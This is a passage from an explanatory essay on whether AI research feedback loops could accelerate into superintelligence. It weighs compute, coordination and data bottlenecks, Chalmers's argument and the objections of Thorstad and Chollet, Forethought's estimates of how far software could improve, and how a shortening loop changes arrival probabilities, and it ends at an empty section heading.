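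Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

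The raw-compute estimate has its own problems. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The estimate also drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold for whether there is a ceiling.

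Both estimates also describe how companies with human researchers responded to changing prices. An AI workforce thousands of times larger would be far outside what those companies experienced, so σ might be different.

### Getting more out of the same chips

One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. They already do this with scaling laws, equations that predict how a model's performance improves with size. If experiments that use a thousandth of the largest run's compute are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for that one run.

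But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the ceiling. The number of experiments the company can run rises a thousandfold once, then stays constant while the AI workforce grows. For rounds to keep shortening, AI has to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that each generation can learn the same amount from smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly find better ways to extrapolate, but they note that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

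In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, so a single small test would have greatly understated its value. Small tests at several sizes did reveal the trend, but no small test can show whether it continues at a scale nobody has tried.

Forethought also replies that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training. If a company can train the same model with half the compute, it can also run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. Whitfill and Wu object that this doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with frontier models. The company would use the better algorithm to train a more capable model, and an experiment at that level would take as large a share of its chips as before.

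Which of them is right depends partly on how the company uses the gain. It could hold the capability of its largest model constant for a while and use the savings for experiments, but its AI workforce would then be less capable in the next round than it otherwise would be. A company under competitive pressure might not want to do this, but it is technically possible.

Finally, some improvements need hardly any compute to test. Engineers can time a faster piece of code in a short run, and an agent can often find a bug by reading the program. Companies can also get more from the same chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. If better selection raised the share of a company's experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten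 to one in two, the same chips would produce five times as many improvements. But selection alone can't increase the number of improvements more than tenfold, because at that point every experiment succeeds.

These replies make a large speed-up on fixed chips more believable than endless acceleration.

### Loops that also improve hardware

Compute sets a ceiling on improvement only while its supply is fixed. If AI also helps design and build chips, the supply of compute becomes part of the loop.

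Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links within a feedback loop, then add the strengths of different loops. One very weak link therefore makes its whole loop weak. If better software barely improves AI's ability to do research, for example, it doesn't matter how productive that research is. A different loop can compensate for a weak one. They also note that the strengths can change, and a loop that accelerates for a time may stop when some input runs short.

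Two feedback loops can accelerate progress together even if neither could alone. Suppose that each doubling of all research to date doubles software quality 0.7 times and the computing power of the available chips 0.5 times. Neither loop would accelerate progress by itself, because both figures are below 1. But the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality multiplied by computing power, so it doubles 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times. The workforce then grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research, and progress accelerates.

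In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields in which progress or automation in one field makes research in the others more productive. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They derive a general condition under which growth becomes super-exponential, which is met if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

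Their simulation, which they call simple, is based on trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth in the simulation still reaches infinity within six years. They find that this result holds despite the tasks AI can't yet do if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's finding for software alone. Chan and colleagues caution that there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

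The six years are not a forecast, because by Ord's theorem growth can't become infinite if each generation of chips takes some minimum time to design and manufacture. The more useful lesson is that a modest contribution from sources other than software can make a loop accelerate when it would otherwise fade.

Forethought roughly estimated a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements based on mathematical work that was unpublished at the time. The two hardware loops are slower but have better odds, so if software progress stalled for lack of compute, acceleration might resume later at the slower pace of chip production.

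### How much research can happen at once

Even with plenty of chips, a larger workforce helps only if its members can do different useful work at the same time. The idea production function does not limit how many can do so.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Trammell calls these methods "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example.

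Two things limit how much extra chips and researchers can speed up AI research. The steps of a training run must happen in order, so extra chips allow more experiments but not faster ones. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results, which gets harder as more people join.

The effect on the loop depends on how quickly the limit rises. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less sharply. If it rises even more slowly, automation makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

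We can use Chan and colleagues' exponents to quantify this, if we assume that the limit applies from the beginning. If the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once doubles whenever software quality does, nine doublings of software quality take 17.3 months, as before. If that number grows only 1.8-fold each time, the nine doublings take about 26 months. At about 1.65-fold, each doubling takes as long as the one before, and the nine take 40.5 months. Below that, each doubling takes longer than the one before. A fairly small shortfall in coordination can therefore remove the acceleration, even though *r* is still 1.39.

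An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary in Trammell's model but not sufficient. The historical data behind *r* provide little evidence about the limit if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than an inability to use them all.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Later training could make AI researchers more varied, and each could become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without adding to their number.

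Nobody has yet measured how these effects balance. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time. Fixing the time would help separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

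### Training data and feedback

Language models got most of their abilities from text that people wrote, and the supply of such text doesn't grow when AI improves. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI systems that outperform them.

Better algorithms can partly offset the data shortage by letting models learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and co-authors that most algorithmic progress in language models has been of this kind. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

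Companies also get training data from subjects where a computer can check the answer. A model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, an automatic test shows whether it succeeded, and the model learns from the result. Better models can attempt harder problems, so the supply of this data grows as models improve. Producing it still takes compute and requires tests that reward the right thing.

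Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can measure the effect of its own changes to training code. Other parts are harder to check. It may take a large training run to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck.

In fields such as biology, advances may depend on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive than feedback from a computer. For example, a round of drug research might take one week of computer work and eight weeks of growing cells to test a compound. If AI made the computer work 100 times as fast, the round would still take slightly over eight weeks. A better AI might need fewer rounds, or learn to predict some results without growing cells, but it can't make the cells grow 100 times as fast. Rounds of AI research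 could therefore keep getting shorter while progress in biology remained limited by the speed of laboratory experiments.

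## Whether many rounds add up to superintelligence

An AI improvement loop can speed up and still produce little total progress. The length of the rounds determines how soon the gains arrive, but total progress depends on the sum of those gains. In Ord's theorem, the length of the rounds and the sum of the gains are separate conditions for infinite growth. Superintelligence requires only finite progress, but the gains must still add up to enough in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

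In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument as explicit premises. He distinguished a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, from an intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Either could happen without the other. If a loop only made AI faster, an AI researcher might do a century of thinking in a day and still miss an idea that a better researcher would have had.

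### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

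Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents progress. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so the argument is more about how capable AI eventually becomes than about when.

The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy isn't a smarter one. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

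Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, a method companies have already extended many times, which makes the premise easier to believe than it was in 2010. The premise could still be false if human intelligence were close to the maximum, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit.

The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats one inference many times. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If it is also 10% better at designing intelligent machines, it can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. This assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

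The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that meant 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers used as an example, 10% gains would have to continue for 49 rounds, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

### What happens when the gains shrink

Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If we count these as points on a scale where the starting level is 100, the total gain is

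10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − ½) = 20

The total gain never exceeds 20%, even if the rounds become so short that infinitely many fit into an afternoon. If each percentage applies to the improved level instead of the original one, the limit is about 21%.

Halving the gain each round is a pessimistic assumption, but gains that shrink more slowly can also fall short of superintelligence. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of the starting level, with each gain compounding on the last.

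| Gain in each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | None |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3%, … | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.3 | 1.6 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the first round raises intelligence by 10% and each later gain is nine tenths of the previous one, intelligence never triples. If the gain in round *n* is 10% divided by *n*, intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes about 60 billion billion rounds to reach 100 times the starting level. To lead to superintelligence, a loop therefore needs gains that stay large for dozens of rounds, even if intelligence has no upper limit.

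These shrinking gains differ from an *r* below 1. In the idea production function, an *r* below 1 makes progress slower and slower, but *A* still passes every level eventually. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the equation's simple form, in which diminishing returns alone can never stop progress. We can therefore use estimates of *r* to judge whether progress accelerates, but not whether it has a ceiling.

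Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still found the proportionality thesis plausible. He thought that, if anything, a 10% increase in ability might produce breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. His example was Alan Turing. A relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing help invent the computer, whereas the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

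### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that this example supports very little. Turing worked at the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so the case can't show that gains stay proportionate over many rounds. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct evidence.

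Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

The claim that many rounds add up to superintelligence is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad attributes this decline to the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty. A single bottleneck can also slow the whole process. Physical limits eventually stop trends such as the shrinking of transistors, the smallest of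 which are only about ten atoms wide. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

Even if ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's example of falling research productivity is Moore's law, which took an 18-fold increase in research effort to sustain. Yet its *r* was close to 5, so progress would have sped up if better chips had supplied the extra researchers. For AI software, Tadepalli estimates *r* at 1.07, which is so close to the threshold that the growing difficulty of finding ideas could still prevent acceleration.

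Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks holds for any bottleneck that doesn't shrink, but it is weaker if the bottleneck keeps shrinking, as the human share of research does in Tadepalli's model.

Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, since it doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, with faster doubling since 2023. But Ord's point about the time between mistakes applies here too, because even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task METR uses. Linear chess ratings are equally poor evidence against exponential growth in intelligence, since they depend just as much on the choice of scale.

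Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's model in which AI reaches infinite intelligence after 18 months. Bostrom assumed that a system gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, because he supposed that past progress in computing had needed roughly constant effort. The 18-fold increase in effort contradicts that. This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but more recent models, such as Chan and colleagues', assume that improvements get harder to find.

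Thorstad's case is stronger the more intelligence the loop has to add. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. They matter more over many orders of magnitude, where even a small decline compounds. His case is therefore stronger against AI that surpasses humans as far as humans surpass mice than against AI that clearly surpasses the best experts in every field.

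### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued more generally in a 2017 essay, whose conclusions *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes, that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice because they run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions that counteract them. Instead, they improve linearly or along an S-shaped curve that levels off. His main example is civilisation, which has long used its own knowledge and tools to create better ones, and which he thinks progresses at a roughly linear pace. In another essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that an exponentially growing number of researchers has produced only linear progress in science. He expects the intelligence of a self-improving AI to stagnate in the same way.

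Chollet also observed that the world has far more programmers and transistors than it did in 1992, yet computers are only incrementally more useful. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that this is subjective and that people tend to perceive exponential improvements as linear. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* disagrees with Chollet and argues that civilisation's progress has already been exponential. As with chess, the disagreement is partly about which scale to use, because Chollet's straight line describes exponential growth if each step along it doubles some quantity.

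A better reply is that civilisation's loop lacks the link that matters most in AI, from discoveries to more researchers. A discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. The number of scientists has grown through population, wealth and education, and each new one takes decades to grow up and train. In AI research, a more efficient way to run a model can add AI researchers within days, and a better training method can make the next generation more capable. Because the number of scientists grew for outside reasons, the history of science doesn't show what happens when discoveries produce the researchers.

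Recent results partly support Chollet. Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, which contradicts the claim that exponential progress is impossible. But research inputs have also grown exponentially, as he would expect. In METR's comparison on NanoGPT, the AI agent made quick gains and then roughly stopped. That looks like the stagnation Chollet predicted, though the comparison involved a single system rather than a series of successively better ones.

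An S-shaped curve is also compatible with superintelligence. Ord expects any intelligence explosion to level off eventually, but says an accelerating model could describe the earlier part well if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Chollet would have to show that the curve levels off near human ability, and the general tendency of growth to slow down isn't enough to show that.

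Rejecting these objections doesn't prove that an explosion will happen. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky sets out only to test Chollet's arguments, not to make the whole case for an explosion. He notes that an invalid argument against an explosion would still be invalid if its conclusion were true.

### More researchers or better ones

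Most models of the loop leave out the increase in intelligence that Chalmers's argument is about. They use *A* for efficiency, so a higher *A* means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent. But he thinks the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion is an important gap.

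Having more researchers can't always make up for lower ability. Tadepalli notes that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and therefore separates two ways that better AI speeds up research. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does with a given amount of compute on those tasks.

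If *L* is the human research staff, *X* is the AI workforce in researcher-equivalents and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, two limits apply to total research capacity *R*:

*R* ≤ *L* + *X*

*R* ≤ *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. Efficiency raises *X* and capability raises α, so improving only one leaves the limit set by the other in place. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only if both values are above 1.

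Tadepalli calibrates the efficiency channel by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Research staff at the leading companies has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, and the table shows the value of *r* that each would give on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Weight | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
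| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5 times | – | 1.07 |

The estimate with the most weight is the only one that measures the cost of running AI, which determines the size of the AI workforce. But it comes from publicly available models over about a year and a half. The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which excluded gains that grow with model size. If that estimate were right for a loop on fixed chips, efficiency gains would fall far short.

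When acceleration failed in Tadepalli's simulations, it was usually because efficiency progress was too slow. In 37% of all cases, capability was strong enough but efficiency was not. The reverse was true in 7%, and neither was strong enough in another 7%. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

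Even when both conditions hold, the result may not be superintelligence. Tadepalli's model measures capability only on tasks that humans can do. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on an existing task. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is central to some other forecasts.

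A labour explosion could still lead to superintelligence indirectly. Human researchers have repeatedly built more capable AI systems, and a vastly larger workforce of similar ability would probably find further improvements if they exist. Chalmers argued that even a small increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

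### Where progress could stop

Ord lists several ceilings that the loop might reach before the limits of intelligence itself, which people who discuss the loop sometimes assume are the only thing that would stop it. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same chips. In a software loop, the starting hardware would also limit progress, and the starting AI might have weaknesses that prevent it from finding a better design.

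Physical limits matter less in the near term. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and it couldn't predict everything in a chaotic system such as the weather. These limits rule out omniscience, but they give no reason to think that the ceiling is close to human ability.

A loop could also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thought this unlikely near the human level, because intelligent systems can vary in so many ways that there are probably many routes forward. Designers can also jump to a promising design instead of improving the current one step by step.

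The more immediate concern is that progress may be uneven. Chalmers noted that a loop might improve programming ability without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems. He replied that better designers might not need those abilities if they could build systems that had them. But designers need a way to tell whether such a system is getting better as they build it.

In fields where a computer can't check a model's answers, performance may level off, and Ord doubts that current methods would succeed there even with unlimited compute. Training data may also lack knowledge that people rarely put into words, or that depends on a particular situation. A loop could therefore make software enormously more efficient while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work. Such AI would not be superintelligent, though it might be far better than any human at mathematics and programming.

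People learn these kinds of work without automatic scoring, so there must be a way to do it. AI researchers might find that way or a better one, but a faster loop in fields with clear scores doesn't guarantee that they will.

### How far software could improve

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives the most detailed estimate of the room left for improvement. They start from an AI that can fully automate AI research and estimate, in factors of ten, how much more efficiently a company could train AI before software reached its limits.

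They assume that the human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations while learning over a lifetime, and that training the starting AI takes 10²⁸. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient. Both figures are very uncertain, so they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

Then they ask how much better software could become at learning than humans are. They consider seven possible sources of improvement and guess a range for each.

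| Possible improvement over human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a system the size of the brain | 10 | 100,000 |
| Only studying relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better study material | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining and extending the strengths of the ablest people | 3 | 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 | 30 |
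| Better coordination between copies | 3 | 10 |
| All multiplied together | About 7,000 | About 90 trillion |

The totals correspond to about four and 14 factors of ten. The upper figure seemed extremely high to Davidson and Houlden, who thought they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to ten factors. Adding the two to six factors needed to match human learning gives a total of six to 16. Chips and software together have recently made AI training about ten times as powerful each year, so Davidson and Houlden treat this total as six to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

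Much of this is judgement, and the final adjustment alone reduced the upper limit about 9,000-fold. The largest item in the table comes from a rule that language models should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number they contain. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, which is far too little by this rule. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains might follow a completely different rule. They also note that the gains would be much larger than any on record. The biggest they found was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model.

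Progress would probably slow long before software reached its limit. Forethought's model lowers *r* by the same amount with each doubling of software quality, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. With the median starting value of 1.2 and the median distance to the ceiling of 11 factors of ten, *r* falls below 1 and progress starts to slow after a sixth of the distance, or slightly less than two factors of ten. If *r* starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than six factors of ten.

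Davidson and Houlden also assume that *r* declines steadily, which they say could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is almost perfect, or fall sharply much earlier because further gains require huge experiments. They cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

Even the low estimate of six factors of ten, a million-fold gain, leaves room for a large increase in ability. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such a gain might let a company run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. They suggest these researchers might be about three times as far above the best human experts as those experts are above typical experts.

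That gain would be much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human in Chalmers's comparison, but it could count as superintelligence under a less extreme definition if it extended to virtually all intellectual work. The gain also requires each doubling of training efficiency to keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. Davidson and Houlden call this arguably an aggressive assumption, because companies may need a lot of compute to produce good enough training data.

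## What a shortening loop does to the odds of arrival by a given date

Nobody knows when the gains from an improvement loop would add up to superintelligence, even if they can, so forecasters give odds of its arrival by a given date. People often say that a loop makes superintelligence "more likely over time". That phrase can mean three things, and only one of them depends on the loop.

### Three meanings of "more likely over time"

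At any pace of progress, the chance that superintelligence arrives by a given date grows as the date moves further away. If it arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2040, so the chance for 2040 can't be smaller than the chance for 2030.

A shortening loop may also raise the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that superintelligence arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The rate can rise because each month contains more improvement than the last.

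Forecasters may raise their estimates of the odds of arrival by a given date because they have learned more, even if the pace of progress stays the same. But a careful forecaster can't expect to keep raising an estimate. Anyone who is sure that next month's evidence will raise it has good reason to raise it today.

Suppose that each of the nine doublings of software quality described earlier has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence if the ones before it have not. The chance that one of the nine does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The constant series takes 40.5 months to reach that chance, and the shortening series takes 17.3. At 17.3 months, the constant series has completed only three doublings, which gives a chance of 27%. The chance per month stays the same throughout the constant series, but in the shortening series it is almost nine times as high during the ninth doubling as during the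 first.

In this example, the loop changes when superintelligence arrives but not how much each doubling contributes to it. If further doublings stopped helping, getting them sooner would make no difference.

A rising hazard rate doesn't prove there is a loop either. Suppose superintelligence needs between one and ten doublings, with each number equally likely. The first doubling has a one in ten chance of being enough. If the first eight are not enough, the ninth has a one in two chance, because only two possibilities remain. The hazard rate rises even if every doubling takes the same 4.5 months.

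### A constant hazard and a rising one

If the hazard rate is *h* throughout a year, the chance of getting through that year without an arrival is *e*^(−*h*). For a hazard of 0.10 a year, this is about 90.5%. Getting through several years means getting through each of them in turn, so these chances multiply and the hazards in the exponent add up:

chance of arrival within *n* years = 1 − *e*^−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)

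Over three years, a constant hazard of 0.10 a year adds up to 0.30, while one that starts at 0.05 and grows by a factor of 1.3 each year adds up to 0.05 + 0.065 + 0.0845, or about 0.20. Over ten years, the totals are 1.0 and about 2.13. These hazards are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival, constant hazard | Chance of arrival, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
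| 3 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 39% | 36% |
| 6 | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 63% | 88% |
| 15 | 78% | Over 99.9% |

The rising hazard passes 0.10 in the fourth year, but the total chance of arrival doesn't catch up until the sixth, because it also depends on the earlier years, when the hazard was lower. Since the starting hazard matters more than its growth for near dates, a loop can make superintelligence less likely within three years than a steady process that starts with a higher hazard, but much more likely within ten.

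If superintelligence doesn't arrive for some time, how a forecast changes also depends on whether it uses a fixed deadline or a moving window. Suppose three years pass without superintelligence. With a constant hazard, the chance of arrival by the original ten-year deadline falls from 63% to 50%, since only seven years remain. With the rising hazard, it falls only from 88% to about 86%. The chance of arrival within the *next* ten years, however, stays at 63% with the constant hazard and rises from 88% to 99% with the rising one. Two people who both believe in the rising hazard could therefore report opposite changes, a slight fall if one uses the original deadline and a considerable rise if the other uses the next ten years.

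### Why compounding need not bring near-certainty

If the hazard keeps rising, the formula soon gives a chance close to 100%, which may be why a compounding process can make superintelligence seem inevitable. But the loop could break down partway, or might not exist at all.

Suppose superintelligence takes nine rounds, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failure ends the loop. The chance that all nine succeed is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Raising that to 95% would require a 99.4% chance of success in each round. Chalmers's example has 49 rounds of 10% gains, and with a 95% chance of success in each, the chance of completing them all is 8%.

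This arithmetic treats the rounds as independent. If they tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, the chance that all nine succeed is higher than 63%. More importantly, many failures aren't permanent. If a company can repeat a failed round, a 5% failure rate makes the loop only about 5% slower. A company can repeat a crashed training run, but a lasting ban or a ceiling on what software can achieve would end the loop.

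Doubt about whether the loop exists has a different effect. Suppose it is an even bet whether there is a loop that gives superintelligence a hazard of 0.5 a year, and that without one superintelligence never arrives. Then four years pass and nothing happens. If the loop existed, the chance of four quiet years was *e*^(−2), or about 0.135. If it didn't, quiet years were certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the loop exists is now

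(0.5 × 0.135) ÷ (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.12

A forecaster should therefore lower the hazard for the next year from 0.25 to about 0.06, even though the hazard inside the supposed loop hasn't changed. In this example, the chance of ever getting superintelligence was also never above 50%, however high the loop's hazard.

Quiet years are much weaker evidence against a loop that starts slowly. If the loop's hazard began at 0.05 and grew by a factor of 1.3 each year, four quiet years would be 73% likely even with the loop running, and the estimated probability that it is running would fall only from 50% to 42%. Someone who expects a slow start can reasonably stay confident for years, but the absence of superintelligence so far does little to test that belief. Measuring the pace of research is more informative than waiting.

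### A loop with random timing

Most models of the loop give a single date. Li and colleagues built one in which the date is partly a matter of luck. They call it a Good process, after I. J. Good. Improvements arrive at random moments, each multiplies software quality *A*, and the average rate at which they arrive depends on how good the software already is:

average rate of improvements = κ × *A*^(λ − β)

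Here κ (kappa) sets the starting pace, and λ and β are the exponents from the idea production function. If λ is larger than β, meaning *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner on average.

If each improvement doubles *A*, Chan and colleagues' exponents give the same average waits as the earlier shortening series, 4.5 months for the first doubling and 19 months for all of them together. But an individual wait can be much shorter or longer than its average. The first doubling has a 26% chance of taking more than six months and a 7% chance of taking more than a year.

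How much luck matters overall depends on the size of the improvements. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the time until *A* becomes infinite in the model. In each case, the logarithm of *A* initially grows at the same average rate.

| Each improvement multiplies *A* by | Average time in months | Range that contains 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost zero |
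| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The arrival date is almost fixed when progress consists of many small improvements, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but it is very uncertain when progress depends on a few breakthroughs. Larger improvements make the average wait longer but a very early date more likely, because two or three lucky breakthroughs are enough.

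Earlier sections described AI progress as mostly incremental, which favours the upper rows. But the size of an improvement can't be read directly from the data, and Li and colleagues treat it as a free choice. An invention such as the transformer could count as one large improvement or many small ones.

In this model, luck affects when *A* becomes infinite, but not whether it does. It certainly will eventually if *r* is above 1, and never will if *r* is 1 or less. The outcome is certain because the model assumes that every improvement arrives sooner or later.

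### Why the uncertainty does not shrink in proportion

As the date gets closer, it becomes easier to predict in absolute terms, but not relative to the time remaining. With doubling-sized improvements, the remaining time at the start averages 19 months, with a 90% range from 9.7 to 31.9. After nine doublings, it averages 1.7 months, with a range from about 0.85 to 2.8. In both cases, the upper end of the range is about 3.3 times the lower end.

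Li and colleagues prove that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays constant, even for an observer who knows the model and all its parameters. This is because a loop that has completed nine doublings looks exactly like a new loop running faster. Its average waits are all shorter by the same factor, but they are just as random as before. An observer who doesn't know the parameters may learn about them as the loop runs, which would reduce a different source of uncertainty.

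This makes it risky to plan for a particular date. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. In the version with doubling-sized improvements, Li and colleagues calculate that the government has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance. There is a 14% chance that the model reaches infinity within the 12 months, even though the average remaining time is 19 months.

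### When nobody knows how strong the loop is

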